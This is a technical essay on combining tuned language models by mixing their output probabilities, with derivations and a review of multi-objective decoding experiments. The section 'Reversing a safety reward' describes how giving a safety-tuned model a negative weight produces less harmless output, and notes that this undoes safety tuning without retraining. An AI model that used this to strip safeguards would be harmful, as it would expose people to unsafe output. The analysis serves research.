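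Exactly optimal policies don't cause this problem if the rewards are finite. Each policy then gives zero probability only to responses that have zero probability under the reference policy, and the optimum for any weights also gives those responses zero probability. In practice, zeros can come from rounding or from sampling rules that discard all but the most likely tokens. A developer should therefore combine the full distributions before discarding tokens. Dekoninck and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that every input distribution gives every token a nonzero probability.

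Very small probabilities are harder to deal with because each weight multiplies the errors in its model's log probabilities, as λ does for a single model. With weights (5, −4), errors of equal size in the two models can add up to nine times that size. Shi and colleagues prove a bound on the loss from imperfect tuning, but only for non-negative weights.

A negative weight also makes the mixture depend on a model's probabilities where training constrains them least. Suppose the example has a fifth response, E, a garbled string with a reference probability of one in a million. The optimal π_2 gives E a probability of one in ten million, but the trained network gives it one in a trillion. This error lowers the trained policy's objective by only about one ten-millionth (with β = 1), so training does almost nothing to correct it. In π_ref²/π_2, however, the error raises the probability of E from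 about 3 in a million to 21 percent.

With a negative weight, underestimating the probability of E does far more harm than overestimating it. If the network overestimates that probability, the mixture only makes an already rare response rarer.

### Steering text away from an attribute

Negative coefficients can help control style and content. Dekoninck and colleagues point out that telling a model to avoid a subject, such as cats, can make it bring the subject up. An alternative is to subtract a model that has the unwanted attribute. One of the earlier methods they express in their notation, from 2021, tunes two small models, one on positive and one on negative samples, and adds λ times the difference between their log probabilities to a larger model. In their own demonstrations, they make a model more formal by doubling the logits it produces with a formal prompt and subtracting those it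 produces without one. They also make a fairy tale more childlike by subtracting a model prompted to sound adult.

The sentiment control test used 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative film reviews. Each model received the first 32 tokens of a review and had to continue it with the opposite sentiment. PREADD, an earlier method, takes the log probabilities of a model prompted for the target sentiment and subtracts 0.6 times those of the same model prompted for the other sentiment. The coefficients 1 and −0.6 sum to 0.4, so under the theorem both are divided by 0.4, and the mixture is M_pos^{2.5}/M_neg^{1.5} when the target is positive. If we treat the positively prompted model as the reference, this is a weight of −1.5 on the reward implied by the negative prompt, with a residual exponent of 2.5 on the reference.

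The table gives results for writing positive continuations of negative reviews. Each entry lists the sentiment score (higher is more positive), then the perplexity, which measures how surprising the text is to the model without an added prompt.

| Model | Positive prompt alone | Negative prompt subtracted | Subtraction through a union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13b | 0.264 / 12.44 | 0.398 / 12.94 | 0.393 / 10.17 |
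| Pythia-12b | 0.221 / 22.68 | 0.353 / 30.28 | 0.337 / 22.86 |
| MPT-7b | 0.227 / 18.41 | 0.322 / 19.56 | 0.375 / 18.47 |

Subtracting the negative prompt improved sentiment more than adding a sentiment classifier to the positive prompt, which gave scores of 0.308 to 0.328. Subtraction also made the text more surprising, especially for Pythia. The same prompts worked with their signs swapped. When the task was to continue positive reviews negatively, subtracting the positive prompt raised the negative-sentiment score from 0.282 to 0.454 for Llama, from 0.322 to 0.507 for Pythia and from 0.255 to 0.421 for MPT.

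The last column uses an operation that Dekoninck and colleagues call a union, which takes the larger of two log probabilities for each token. They subtract 0.96 times the union of the two prompted models from the positive one. The coefficients sum to 0.04, and after division by that sum the logarithm of the result is, up to a constant,

log M_pos − 24 · max(0, log(M_neg/M_pos))

Tokens that the negative prompt makes more likely are heavily penalized, and all others keep their probability under the positive prompt before normalization. A token gets no boost from having an extremely low probability under M_neg, which removes the danger from underestimates. The implied reward is never positive, so the normalizer stays finite even over an infinite set of tokens.

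This probably explains why the union gave lower perplexity than plain subtraction for all three models, with similar or better sentiment. In GPT-4's comparisons of the two, the union won by 41 to 35 percent for Llama, 38 to 32 for Pythia and 39 to 29 for MPT, and the rest were ties. In the other direction, the margins were only one to three points.

The experiments show that negative exponents can give useful control at moderate strength. They don't test whether the mixture matches the optimal policy that retraining would give, because these models differ in their prompts rather than in being tuned with a KL-penalized objective.

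### Reversing a safety reward

In 2024, Shi and colleagues applied negative weights to two models they had tuned from Alpaca-7B, one on judgments of which of two responses was better and the other on judgments of which was safer. They gave the safety model increasingly negative weights and raised the other model's weight so that the two always summed to one. Separate models scored the responses to 200 prompts for helpfulness and harmlessness, and higher scores were better on both.

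| Weights (better, safer) | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Helpfulness minus harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 7.28 | −8.26 | 15.54 |
| (2, −1) | 7.45 | −11.96 | 19.41 |
| (3, −2) | 8.59 | −13.47 | 22.06 |
| (4, −3) | 8.68 | −13.78 | 22.46 |
| (5, −4) | 7.49 | −14.88 | 22.37 |

Harmlessness fell at every step, while helpfulness rose and then dropped back almost to where it started. Shi and colleagues also tried averaging the models' parameters with the same weights. The averaged model stopped producing meaningful responses once the safety weight reached −2, and at (5, −4) its text was degenerate. Combining logits always gives a valid distribution over tokens, but extrapolating parameters can produce a network unlike any that training has reached. The two methods give the same result if the models differ only in a final linear layer.

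The results must come from the weighted sum of log probabilities, which is the rule for the usual KL penalty. For the reversed KL divergence and the α-divergences, the code that Shi and colleagues give takes the logarithm of each weight, and a negative number has no real logarithm. The simplified rule for the reversed divergence also fails mathematically, because it makes each token's probability proportional to the reciprocal of w_1/π_1 + w_2/π_2, which can be negative. The exact optimum avoids this with the term c/π_ref, which the simplified rule leaves out.

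We can partly check the scores against the theory. If the safety weight is −k, the combined reward is r_1 + k(r_1 − r_2), so under the exact mixture the expected difference r_1 − r_2 can't fall as k rises. The difference between the two scores, in the last column of the table, rises and then levels off, with a final drop too small to mean much on 200 prompts. The check is approximate because the scoring models don't measure the rewards implied by the tuned models, and because decoding mixed the models token by token. Mixing this way can considerably weaken the effect of a negative weight. In the example with four responses, if A and B share a first token and C and D share another, token-by-token mixing at (2, −1) gives A a probability of 0.718 instead of 0.974.

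Shi and colleagues conclude that a model tuned for a reward has also learned the negative of that reward, so there is no need to tune an unsafe model separately. This holds in the exact theory because changing the sign of the log ratio of π_2 to π_ref reverses every difference in reward. Anyone who can compute the probabilities of a safety-tuned model and its reference can therefore also compute the policy for the opposite reward. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their method could be misused to generate harmful content.

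For trained networks, the conclusion also requires the log ratio to be accurate on responses that safety tuning made rare. Harmlessness fell steadily without a collapse in helpfulness, which suggests that the log ratio was accurate enough to steer the model. But the weight on helpfulness rose from 1 to 5 at the same time, and that increase alone may make a model less harmless. Weights of (1, −k), with exponent k on the reference policy, would keep the helpfulness weight fixed at 1, and π_ref²/π_2 would test the reversed safety reward alone.

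## Models trained from different references or with different coefficients

The derivation for two rewards with weights that sum to one used the same β and the same reference model for both. Models from different developers seldom share either, but a developer who knows how the β values and reference models differed can correct for the difference exactly.

### Different KL coefficients

Suppose π_i is optimal for r_i at its own coefficient β_i, still with the common reference π_ref, and we want the best policy for Σ_i w_i r_i at some coefficient β. The log ratio now gives the reward through the model's own coefficient:

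r_i(y) = β_i · log(π_i(y)/π_ref(y)) + constant

Putting this into the closed form at β gives

π_w(y) = π_ref(y)^{1 − Σ_i w_i β_i/β} · Π_i π_i(y)^{w_i β_i/β} / Z

A model tuned under a stronger penalty gets a larger exponent, because the penalty made its log ratios smaller for the same differences in reward.

With β_1 = 0.1, β_2 = 0.05, a target coefficient of 0.1 and equal weights of 0.5, the exponents are 0.5 · 0.1/0.1 = 0.5 for π_1 and 0.5 · 0.05/0.1 = 0.25 for π_2, which leaves 0.25 for the reference. The reference stays in the mixture even though the weights sum to one. It drops out only when the target coefficient equals Σ_i w_i β_i, which is 0.075 here, and the exponents are then 2/3 and 1/3.

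A developer who overlooks the difference and sets both exponents to 0.5 still gets an optimal policy, but for different weights. Dividing each exponent by its model's coefficient gives 5 for r_1 and 10 for r_2, so the policy is optimal for weights of 1/3 and 2/3 with a KL coefficient of 1/15, or about 0.067.

The example with four responses shows the size of the error. Keep β_1 = 1 and tune the second model at β_2 = 0.5, so that π_2 becomes (0.003, 0.821, 0.173, 0.002). With equal weights and a target of β = 1, the two mixtures are:

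| Exponents (π_1, π_2, π_ref) | A | B | C | D | Expected r_1 | Expected r_2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.273 | 0.273 | 0.409 | 0.045 | 1.66 | 1.66 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.103 | 0.414 | 0.466 | 0.017 | 1.31 | 2.17 |

The first row is the same policy as before, because the corrected exponents undo the change in β_2. In the second row, B is four times as likely as A, although the developer meant to treat the rewards equally, and the objective falls from 1.48 to 1.37.

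### The scale of the reward

The optimal policy depends on r_i and β_i only through their ratio, so the π_2 in the table could also have come from tuning on 2r_2 at β = 1. A weight can therefore be interpreted only relative to the reward's scale in training. If one reward model gives scores between −1 and 1 and another between −10 and 10, the second dominates when the weights are equal.

When the reward function is available, we can measure β_i from any two responses to the same prompt that differ in reward. β_i is the difference in reward divided by the difference in log ratio. For B and A under the new π_2, these differences are 2.77 and 5.55, so β_2 is 0.5.

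The nominal β can mislead even when a developer has recorded it, because some training methods discard the scale of the reward. Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026) found this in *PoEM* when they compared mixtures with models tuned directly on a combined reward. They tuned one set of 20 models with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that scores several responses to a prompt against each other, and another set with DPO, on pairs ranked by the reward. With both methods, a tuned model moved about equally far from the reference regardless of the size of its reward.

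If a recipe divides each reward by its standard deviation s, the effective coefficient is sβ. The average of n uncorrelated rewards, each with standard deviation one, has standard deviation 1/√n. A model tuned directly on that average therefore has an effective coefficient of β/√n, while the mixture with exponents 1/n is optimal for coefficient β. To match the tuned model, we multiply the mixture's combined log ratio by √n, which is 4 for sixteen rewards.

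Hamidieh and colleagues found that the uncorrected mixtures were too weak, especially when they combined more rewards. When the researchers scaled the combined log ratio up to the size of a typical single model's, the mixtures recovered 83 to 100 percent of the gain in reward from direct tuning. For models tuned on learned reward models with PPO, another reinforcement learning algorithm, the mixtures recovered 78 to 108 percent without correction.

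A similar reward doesn't guarantee a similar policy. With GRPO, the corrected mixture was closer than the reference to the directly tuned model in KL divergence for all 32 combined rewards, but with DPO it was closer for only 13 of 32.

### Different references

Now let every model have the same coefficient β, but its own reference ρ_i. Each tuned policy is proportional to ρ_i · exp(r_i/β), so for weights that sum to one

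Π_i π_i(y)^{w_i} ∝ Π_i ρ_i(y)^{w_i} · exp( Σ_i w_i r_i(y)/β )

This is the closed form for the weighted reward, with the geometric mixture of the references in place of π_ref. If ρ_w is that mixture and F is its normalizer, the identity behind the KL barycenter gives

Σ_i w_i KL(π‖ρ_i) = KL(π‖ρ_w) − log F

F doesn't depend on π, so the product of the tuned models is the optimal policy for the weighted reward under the penalty β Σ_i w_i KL(π‖ρ_i). Raising w_1 increases both the importance of r_1 and the penalty for diverging from ρ_1.

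To choose the reference independently, we divide each tuned model by its own reference and attach the ratios to whichever model we prefer. With unequal coefficients as well, the formula is

π_w(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · Π_i (π_i(y)/ρ_i(y))^{w_i β_i/β}

Shi and colleagues use this reasoning to explain proxy-tuning, a method that tunes a small model and applies its log ratio to a larger one. They also propose a version with several small tuned models. Whether the reward implied by a small model suits the large one has to be tested empirically, because it doesn't follow from the algebra.

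Suppose the second model in the example started from ρ_2 = (0.3, 0.3, 0.02, 0.38), which rarely gives C. With β = 1, tuning on r_2 gives (0.053, 0.848, 0.032, 0.067). The equal-weight product of this model and π_1 gives C a probability of only 0.175, although C has the highest combined reward. Dividing each model by its own reference and applying both ratios to the original reference brings C back to 0.409.

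The division works only where ρ_2 is positive. If ρ_2 gave C zero probability, the tuned model would too, and the ratio would be 0/0. Very small probabilities make the ratio unreliable, as they do with negative weights.

### One reward and several references

Aminian and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models*, study the case of a single reward r. They maximize E_π[r] − β Σ_i α_i KL(π‖ρ_i), where the α_i lie between zero and one and sum to one, over a finite set of responses. They prove that the optimum is

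π*(y) = Π_i ρ_i(y)^{α_i} · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

and that its value is β log Z. They describe the exact solution as an open problem until then, though the proof needs only the identity above and the usual closed form. With r = Σ_i w_i r_i and α_i = w_i, their optimum is the product of tuned models from the previous section. If a developer tunes a separate model on the same r from each reference, the product of those models, each raised to α_i, is also this optimum.

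An earlier paper, *Multi-Reference Preference Optimization for Large Language Models* (Le, Tran and colleagues, 2024), maximizes a lower bound on the same objective. Its solution replaces the geometric mixture of the references with their weighted harmonic mean, which is smaller when the references disagree. With equal weights, the harmonic mean of 0.2 and one in a million is 0.000002, compared with 0.00045 for the geometric mean. Both means are zero for any response to which at least one reference gives zero probability.

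Aminian and colleagues also bound the loss from learning the reward from n human comparisons. Their bound on the shortfall in the penalized objective shrinks in proportion to 1/n, and their bound on the shortfall in expected reward shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. These results assume that rewards lie between zero and a maximum R, that the true reward belongs to a finite set of candidates, and that no policy near the mixed reference makes any response more than a fixed number of times as likely as the reference does. The first bound contains the factor 128 · R² · e^{4R}, which already exceeds a trillion at R = 5, so it is more useful for showing how fast the loss shrinks than for estimating how much data is needed.

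The theory gives little help in choosing the α_i. Aminian and colleagues suggest choosing them, for each prompt, to maximize the optimal value. But they prove that this value is at most the weighted average of the values attainable with each reference alone, so putting all the weight on one reference always attains the maximum. Le and colleagues weight each reference by how strongly it distinguishes the two responses in a comparison, whether or not it favors the one that people preferred. According to *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs* (2025), the experiments by Aminian and colleagues used only two references, so larger sets remain untested.

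### Models tuned in sequence

Developers often tune a model for one purpose and then tune the result for another. The second model's reference is then the first tuned model. With a common β,

π_2(y) ∝ π_1(y) · exp(r_2(y)/β) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp( (r_1(y) + r_2(y))/β )

so π_2 already contains r_1. Mixing the two with weights that sum to one gives

π_1(y)^{w_1} · π_2(y)^{w_2} ∝ π_ref(y) · exp( ((w_1 + w_2) r_1(y) + w_2 r_2(y))/β )

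The weight on r_1 is w_1 + w_2 = 1, so changing w_1 and w_2 changes only the influence of r_2. In the example, equal weights give (0.414, 0.103, 0.466, 0.017). This is the second row of the earlier table with A and B exchanged, because ignoring the training history now gives r_1 twice the weight of r_2.

Dividing each model by its correct reference restores the intended weights:

π_ref · (π_1/π_ref)^{w_1} · (π_2/π_1)^{w_2} = π_ref^{1−w_1} · π_1^{w_1−w_2} · π_2^{w_2}

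When the weights are equal, the exponent of π_1 is zero and the optimal policy is an even mixture of π_2 and the original reference, which in the example is again (0.273, 0.273, 0.409, 0.045). When w_2 is larger than w_1, the exponent of π_1 is negative even though both weights are positive, so the mixture becomes sensitive to responses to which π_1 assigns too little probability.

Sometimes the developer wants r_1 to keep its full weight. In *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization*, Wachi, Tran and colleagues (2024) maximize helpfulness subject to a minimum average level of safety. Under mild conditions, the best policy is also optimal for helpfulness plus some weight w times safety. They prove that tuning for helpfulness at β and then tuning the result for safety at β/w produces this policy. In theory the order doesn't matter, because the exponentials of the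 two rewards multiply. The proof relies on this multiplication, so it applies only to the usual direction of the KL penalty.

Wachi and colleagues used DPO to tune Alpaca-7B for helpfulness and safety in both orders, and GPT-4 judged the responses. Performance was broadly comparable, but some settings differed noticeably, especially when safety came first and the second stage used a coefficient of 0.01. They suspect limits of the model or imperfect optimization, but their choice of coefficients could also contribute. The first stage used 0.1 when it tuned for helpfulness but 0.01 when it tuned for safety. The theory predicts that the two orders will agree if each objective keeps the same coefficient in both, such as 0.1 for helpfulness and 0.01 for safety. Two runs that share only the second-stage coefficient needn't agree.

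To avoid tuning a model for every w, they also tuned one model with a large safety weight and averaged its parameters with those of the helpfulness model. This worked better than averaging two models tuned separately from the same start. One possible reason is that, in theory, the corresponding mixture of probabilities would keep helpfulness at full weight and vary only safety, while a mixture of separately tuned models reduces the weight on helpfulness as it raises the weight on safety.

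Repeated tuning on a single reward follows the same algebra. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) considers training that periodically replaces the reference with the current policy. After k complete rounds, the policy is proportional to π_ref · exp(k r/β), which is the optimum for a coefficient of β/k. In the paper's experiments, resets and a lower coefficient gave equivalent reward model scores, but resets gave a significantly higher true reward. The closed form can't explain that difference, so the paper looks for the cause in how optimization proceeds.

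*Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) splits the penalty between the initial model, with share α, and the current policy, with share 1 − α. This is equivalent to a single penalty toward their geometric mixture. If every round reached its optimum, the total weight on the reward would grow as 1, 1 + (1 − α), 1 + (1 − α) + (1 − α)², approaching 1/α. The effective coefficient would therefore approach αβ, whereas under repeated resets it keeps falling toward zero.

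### When the training history is unknown

All these corrections require information that the tuned policies don't contain. A model tuned from π_1 on r_2 and a model tuned from π_ref on r_1 + r_2 have the same optimal distribution, so we can't distinguish them by measuring their probabilities. The same is true of a model tuned on r with coefficient β and a model tuned on 2r with coefficient 2β.

Not knowing a model's coefficient β_i is a smaller problem than not knowing its reference ρ_i. The coefficient is one number per model, and a developer can still reach every policy in the family by trying different exponents. Using π_ref in place of an unknown ρ_i adds β_i log(ρ_i/π_ref) to the implied reward. This error is unknown for every response, and changing the exponent scales it together with the intended reward.

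Scores for a sample of responses can supply some of the missing information. Hamidieh and colleagues score responses with the target reward, subtract each prompt's average from the scores and from the models' log ratios to π_ref, and then regress the scores on the log ratios. If the models are optimal and share π_ref, the fitted coefficients are w_i β_i, and dividing them by the target β gives the exponents even if the β_i are unknown.

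The regression can also correct for models that were trained in sequence without the developer's knowledge, provided π_ref and π_1 are among the available models. For equal weights in the example, it would give coefficients of zero for π_1 and 0.5 for π_2, which is the correct mixture. If the true reference of π_2 is missing, the extra term generally remains, because no combination of the available log ratios cancels it.

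A poor fit on fresh responses gives some warning of this. Hamidieh and colleagues called the quality of that fit "coverage" and used it to predict the results of tuning on rewards that none of the mixed models had been trained on. They counted a prediction as a failure if it recovered less than half the gain in reward and was no closer to the tuned model than the reference was. Three of the 23 predictions with high coverage failed, compared with 15 of the other 27. The check can still miss errors on responses too rare to appear in the sample.

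## Three tuned language models combined: the multi-objective decoding experiments

Shi and colleagues tested the product formula on language models in 2024 and named the method multi-objective decoding (MOD). Apart from one test of negative weights on safety-tuned models, their weights were non-negative and summed to one, so the reference model dropped out of the formula and they needed only the tuned models. They compared the mixtures with retraining a model on the weighted reward and with averaging the tuned models' parameters.

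### The decoding rule and the most probable response

Given the text so far, y_{<t}, MOD chooses the next token by

y_t = argmax_s Π_i π_i(y_{<t}, s)^{w_i}

where π_i(y_{<t}, s) is the probability, under model i, of that text followed by the token s. The text so far contributes the same factor for every s, so MOD simply takes the token with the largest weighted sum of logits. The models must use the same tokenizer (the program that divides text into tokens), because otherwise their logits would refer to different vocabularies. Every model has to process the text. Shi and colleagues reduced the memory this takes by storing tuned models as small sets of changes to a shared base model, or by spreading the models over several devices.

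Choosing tokens this way doesn't sample from π_w. Shi and colleagues justify the method with a theorem about the mode of π_w, its most probable response. For some reward level c, the mode has the highest reference probability among all responses with a combined reward of at least c. To prove this, let y′ be the mode and set c = r_w(y′). If another response had a combined reward of at least c and a higher reference probability than y′, its product π_ref(y) · exp(r_w(y)/β) would be higher, so y′ would not be the mode.

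The calculation determines the level c, so a developer can't set it in advance. The proof also works with any positive, increasing function in place of the exponential, so the theorem doesn't determine how much reward to require. In the example with four responses and weights of (0.7, 0.3), the mode is A, with a combined reward of 1.94. C has a higher combined reward, 2.20, but A is more likely under the reference. Halving the KL coefficient would make C the mode and raise c to 2.20.

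Greedy decoding can also miss the mode. Suppose again that A and B begin with the token x, and C and D with the token y, and that the weights are (0.6, 0.4). The mode is C, with a probability of 0.401. But both tuned policies give x a probability of 0.718, so MOD picks x and then A, which has a combined reward of only 1.66. The published algorithm can keep several partial responses at once, and keeping two would find C here, but the experiments kept one.

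The experiments don't test the optimality result directly, because they measure the reward of one greedy response per prompt, without the penalty, while the result concerns the expected reward minus the penalty when responses are sampled from π_w. Shi and colleagues say that they can't measure the divergence directly because MOD doesn't provide a sampling policy, and they print sample responses as evidence that the text stays close to the reference. (A policy that always gives the response y has a divergence of −log π_ref(y), which is easy to compute but large for any long text.) One sample, a summary from an equal-weight mixture of a model tuned for quality and a model tuned for faithfulness, mentions a "potential gold digger" who doesn't appear in the original post.

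### Summaries and assistants

For the first experiment, Shi and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B to summarize Reddit posts and used the result as the reference model. They then tuned it twice with PPO, once on a reward model for summary quality and once on a reward model for faithfulness. They mixed the two tuned models at 11 weightings, from (0, 1) to (1, 0) in steps of 0.1, and scored summaries of 2,000 test posts. MOD generally gave better combinations of the two scores than averaging the models' parameters or retraining with PPO on the weighted reward.

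MOD's lead over retraining is surprising, because MOD only approximates the policy that perfect retraining would produce. Retraining may not have reached its optimum, or the mixtures may have gained reward by moving further from the reference. We can't tell which from the scores without the divergences from the reference. The scores show that MOD can match retraining, which takes much more compute because each weighting needs a new run, and each PPO run took 18 hours.

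The second experiment used an assistant, also based on LLaMA-2-7B, and three rewards: helpfulness, harmlessness and humor. When prompted to explain what two-factor authentication is, the humor-tuned model generated only a question about what the user meant. An equal-weight mixture of that model and the helpfulness model generated an explanation of the term, then a question about which account the user wanted to protect. With two rewards at a time, MOD outperformed parameter averaging for every pair but did worse than retraining for harmlessness and humor.

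With all three rewards weighted equally, MOD's combined score was 12.8 percent higher than that of parameter averaging. The table shows this figure alongside the single models' scores. Its last column is the unweighted average of the other three.

| Model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Humor | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned for helpfulness | 1.91 | −1.15 | −0.44 | 0.11 |
| Tuned for harmlessness | −0.83 | 1.62 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
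| Tuned for humor | −0.11 | 0.45 | 1.64 | 0.66 |
| MOD, equal weights | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Averaged parameters, equal weights | 0.49 | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.39 |

The 12.8 percent is the difference between 0.44 and 0.39. Both are below the 0.66 of the model tuned for humor alone. At all ten mixed weightings that Shi and colleagues report, some single model also has a higher weighted score than either way of combining the three. Choosing a model at random for each prompt does about as well as MOD. With probabilities of 27, 40 and 33 percent for the three models in the order of the table, the expected scores are 0.15, 0.49 and 0.67, almost exactly those of the equal-weight mixture.

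This doesn't contradict the theory, under which the mixture is only optimal for reward after the penalty. If the theory held exactly here, the humor model's penalty would have to exceed the mixture's by at least 0.22, the difference in their average scores. A mixture of policies that disagree does tend to stay closer to the reference. In the example with four responses, the equal-weight mixture has a divergence of 0.17, compared with 0.47 for each tuned policy. Average scores also don't show whether each response is a compromise or some are very funny and others very safe. But on raw reward alone, the experiment gives no reason to prefer the mixture to a random choice of model.

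At each of the ten mixed weightings, averaging the models' parameters gave more helpful responses than MOD, but less harmless and less humorous ones. Which method has the higher weighted score therefore depends on the weights and on the scales of the reward models. MOD scored higher at seven weightings. Averaging scored higher at the other three, (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) and (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), where helpfulness had at least as much weight as any other reward.

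On the safety task, with two models tuned from Alpaca-7B by DPO, MOD again generally outperformed parameter averaging. It did slightly worse than MODPO, a retraining method that uses the log ratio of one tuned model as a reward while fitting another model to preference data. MODPO must train a separate model for each weighting.

### Why averaged parameters can miss the optimum

Parameter averaging, known in this setting as "rewarded soups", builds one network with parameters Σ_i w_i θ_i, where θ_i are the parameters of π_i. The case for its optimality assumes that the best parameters for any weighted reward are a weighted average of the θ_i, possibly with weights other than the w_i. Shi and colleagues give a small counterexample to this assumption.

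Suppose the reference gives three responses equal probability, β = 1, and reward r_i is 1 for response i and 0 for the others. A network computes the logits by setting any negative entries of a three-number vector a to zero and multiplying the result by a 3 × 3 matrix B. The network for r_i has a 1 in position i of a and in row i, column i of B, with zeros everywhere else. Its logits are 1 for response i and 0 for the other two, which is optimal for r_i.

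Averaging the three networks with non-negative coefficients λ_i that sum to one gives response i a logit of λ_i², because λ_i appears once in a and once in B. For reward weights of (0, 1/3, 2/3), the optimal logits are t, t + 1/3 and t + 2/3, where t can be any constant. To match them, the coefficients would have to be the square roots of these numbers, so t can't be negative. The square roots then add up to at least √(1/3) + √(2/3) ≈ 1.39 rather than one, so no average of the three networks is optimal. Combining the networks' logits using the reward weights gives 0, 1/3 and 2/3, which are the optimal logits with t = 0.

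The loss in this example is small. With λ_i = w_i, the averaged network has logits of 0, 0.11 and 0.44. Its objective is 0.005 below the optimum, about an eighth of the optimum's gain over the reference. The counterexample rules out a general guarantee, but it doesn't show that averaging usually does badly.

Averaging the models' parameters and averaging their logits give the same result when the models differ only in a final linear layer. If every model computes the same vector z and multiplies it by its own matrix V_i, averaging the matrices gives logits (Σ_i w_i V_i) z, which equals the weighted sum of the separate logits V_i z. The two methods also give nearly the same result when tuning has changed the parameters very little, because the logits then change almost linearly with the parameters. This may be why averaging parameters is often competitive for models tuned from the same starting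 point.

Without a common starting point, averaging parameters can fail even for models that behave identically. A transformer's attention layers multiply two sets of vectors, called queries and keys. Reversing the signs of both leaves the products, and so the model's output, unchanged. Shi and colleagues did this in the last two layers of one of two T5-Large models, which they had tuned for relevance and factuality. Averaging had performed comparably to MOD before the change but fell noticeably behind afterward, because it was now adding parameters of opposite sign. MOD was unaffected because it uses only the models' outputs.

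### Mixing TÜLU models of different sizes

MOD can mix models of different sizes if they share a vocabulary, whereas parameter averaging requires networks of the same shape. In their last main experiment, Shi and colleagues mixed three models from the TÜLU 2 family of open models. CodeTÜLU-2-7B has 7 billion parameters and was trained to imitate examples of code. The other two have 13 billion parameters each and were trained with DPO, TÜLU-2-HH for safety and TÜLU-2-Ultra for general response quality. The table gives scores for programming (Codex), grade-school mathematics (GSM), reasoning (BBH) and toxic output (Toxigen, where lower is better). Weights are in the order of the first three rows.

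| Model or weights | Codex | GSM | BBH | Toxigen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeTÜLU-2-7B | 41.68 | 33 | 49.1 | 5 |
| TÜLU-2-HH-13B | 26.2 | 45.5 | 48.3 | 0 |
| TÜLU-2-Ultra-13B | 27.4 | 49.5 | 49.4 | 1.1 |
| (0.33, 0.33, 0.34) | 21.95 | 48.5 | 55.74 | 0.01 |
| (0.57, 0.1, 0.33) | 35.37 | 49 | 55 | 0.63 |
| (0.75, 0.1, 0.15) | 45.12 | 44 | 52.96 | 0.58 |

With weights (0.75, 0.1, 0.15), the mixture scored higher than all three models in reasoning and programming. Shi and colleagues emphasize that it improved on CodeTÜLU by 7.9 to 33.3 percent on the three capability tests. The largest gain was in mathematics, where the mixture still scored lower than both of the larger models. With nearly equal weights, the programming score dropped to 21.95, lower than that of any model in the mixture, so a mixture's score can fall outside the range of its components' scores.

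The theorem doesn't cover these results. A model with 7 billion parameters and one with 13 billion can't have been tuned from the same reference, and without a common reference the product is optimal for a penalty toward a geometric mixture of the references. CodeTÜLU also learned from examples, without a reward or a KL penalty. Shi and colleagues assume that such training implicitly optimizes some reward under a KL penalty. This is always formally true, since any policy that gives every response some probability is optimal when the reward is its log ratio to the reference, but it doesn't show whether the implied reward is useful. The benchmarks also don't measure the rewards that the mixture combines.

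The reasoning gains may instead come from errors cancelling out, which often happens when the combined predictors make different mistakes. An equal-weight mixture of only CodeTÜLU and TÜLU-2-HH had the highest reasoning score, 56.39, although neither model reached 50 alone.

### MOD as a baseline in later work

Newer methods tested against MOD have mostly beaten it, though not always at the task it was designed for. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models*, aim to raise whichever reward is lowest. They mixed versions of Gemma-2-2B-it, a chat model with 2 billion parameters, that had been tuned with GRPO for harmlessness and helpfulness. They tried six weightings, including each model alone. On the lower of the two rewards, both MOD and parameter averaging did worse than controlled decoding with equal weights. Controlled decoding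 leaves the model untuned. It drafts 16 continuations of 16 tokens each, predicts their final rewards with a trained value function, and keeps the best.

MOD was not set up to protect the lower reward. Controlled decoding also used much more computation, taking 3.14 seconds to generate 100 tokens, about ten times as long as the untuned model. Its value functions were trained directly from the scoring models, whereas MOD used the rewards only through the tuned policies.

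The policy that Son and colleagues seek is in theory a geometric mixture. The objective J_w(π) is linear in the weights and concave in π, so we can exchange the order of optimization:

max_π min_w J_w(π) = min_w max_π J_w(π)

The best worst-case policy is therefore π_w for the weights that minimize the best attainable value. In the four-response example, these weights are equal and the value is 1.48. A developer can't find the weights from the tuned policies alone, because adding a constant to one reward for a given prompt leaves its tuned policy unchanged but can change which reward is lowest. Son and colleagues use their value functions to choose new weights for each block of text, while MOD keeps the same weights throughout.

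In *Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested their method, CAGE, on the trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness, using the older Alpaca-7B. They report the average weighted reward and the hypervolume, which measures the region of score combinations that a method's results match or exceed. Higher is better for both.

| Method | Average weighted reward | Hypervolume |
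|---|---|---|
| MOD | 0.513 | 114.05 |
| GenARM | 0.506 | 110.66 |
| PARM | 0.502 | 102.64 |
| CAGE | 0.795 | 261.26 |

MOD did slightly better than GenARM and PARM, which guide an untuned model with reward models that score each token. CAGE, which treats the objectives as competing parties that each offer the model incentives, did far better. But Chen and colleagues describe MOD as combining models "in parameter space", which means averaging their parameters. If they did average parameters, the first row is not evidence about mixing probabilities.

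In *ParetoHqD*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025) object to weighted sums in general. Suppose one response scores (1, 0) on two rewards, another (0, 1), and a third (0.4, 0.4). No weighting makes the third response best, although some users would prefer it to either extreme. The objection is weaker for policies that sample, because choosing between the extremes with equal probability gives an average of (0.5, 0.5). Greedy decoding can't do this because it always gives the same response to a prompt. The KL penalty helps only if the reference favors the third response strongly enough to make it the most likely response.

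### How training errors affect the mixture

Let p_i be the optimal policy for r_i and π_i the policy that training produced. Shi and colleagues bound the loss from imperfect tuning by 2 · exp(C) · L, where L is the largest error in any log π_i(y) and C is an upper bound on the divergences KL(π_ref‖π_i) and KL(π_ref‖p_i). The loss here is a KL divergence, so in units of reward the bound is 2β · exp(C) · L.

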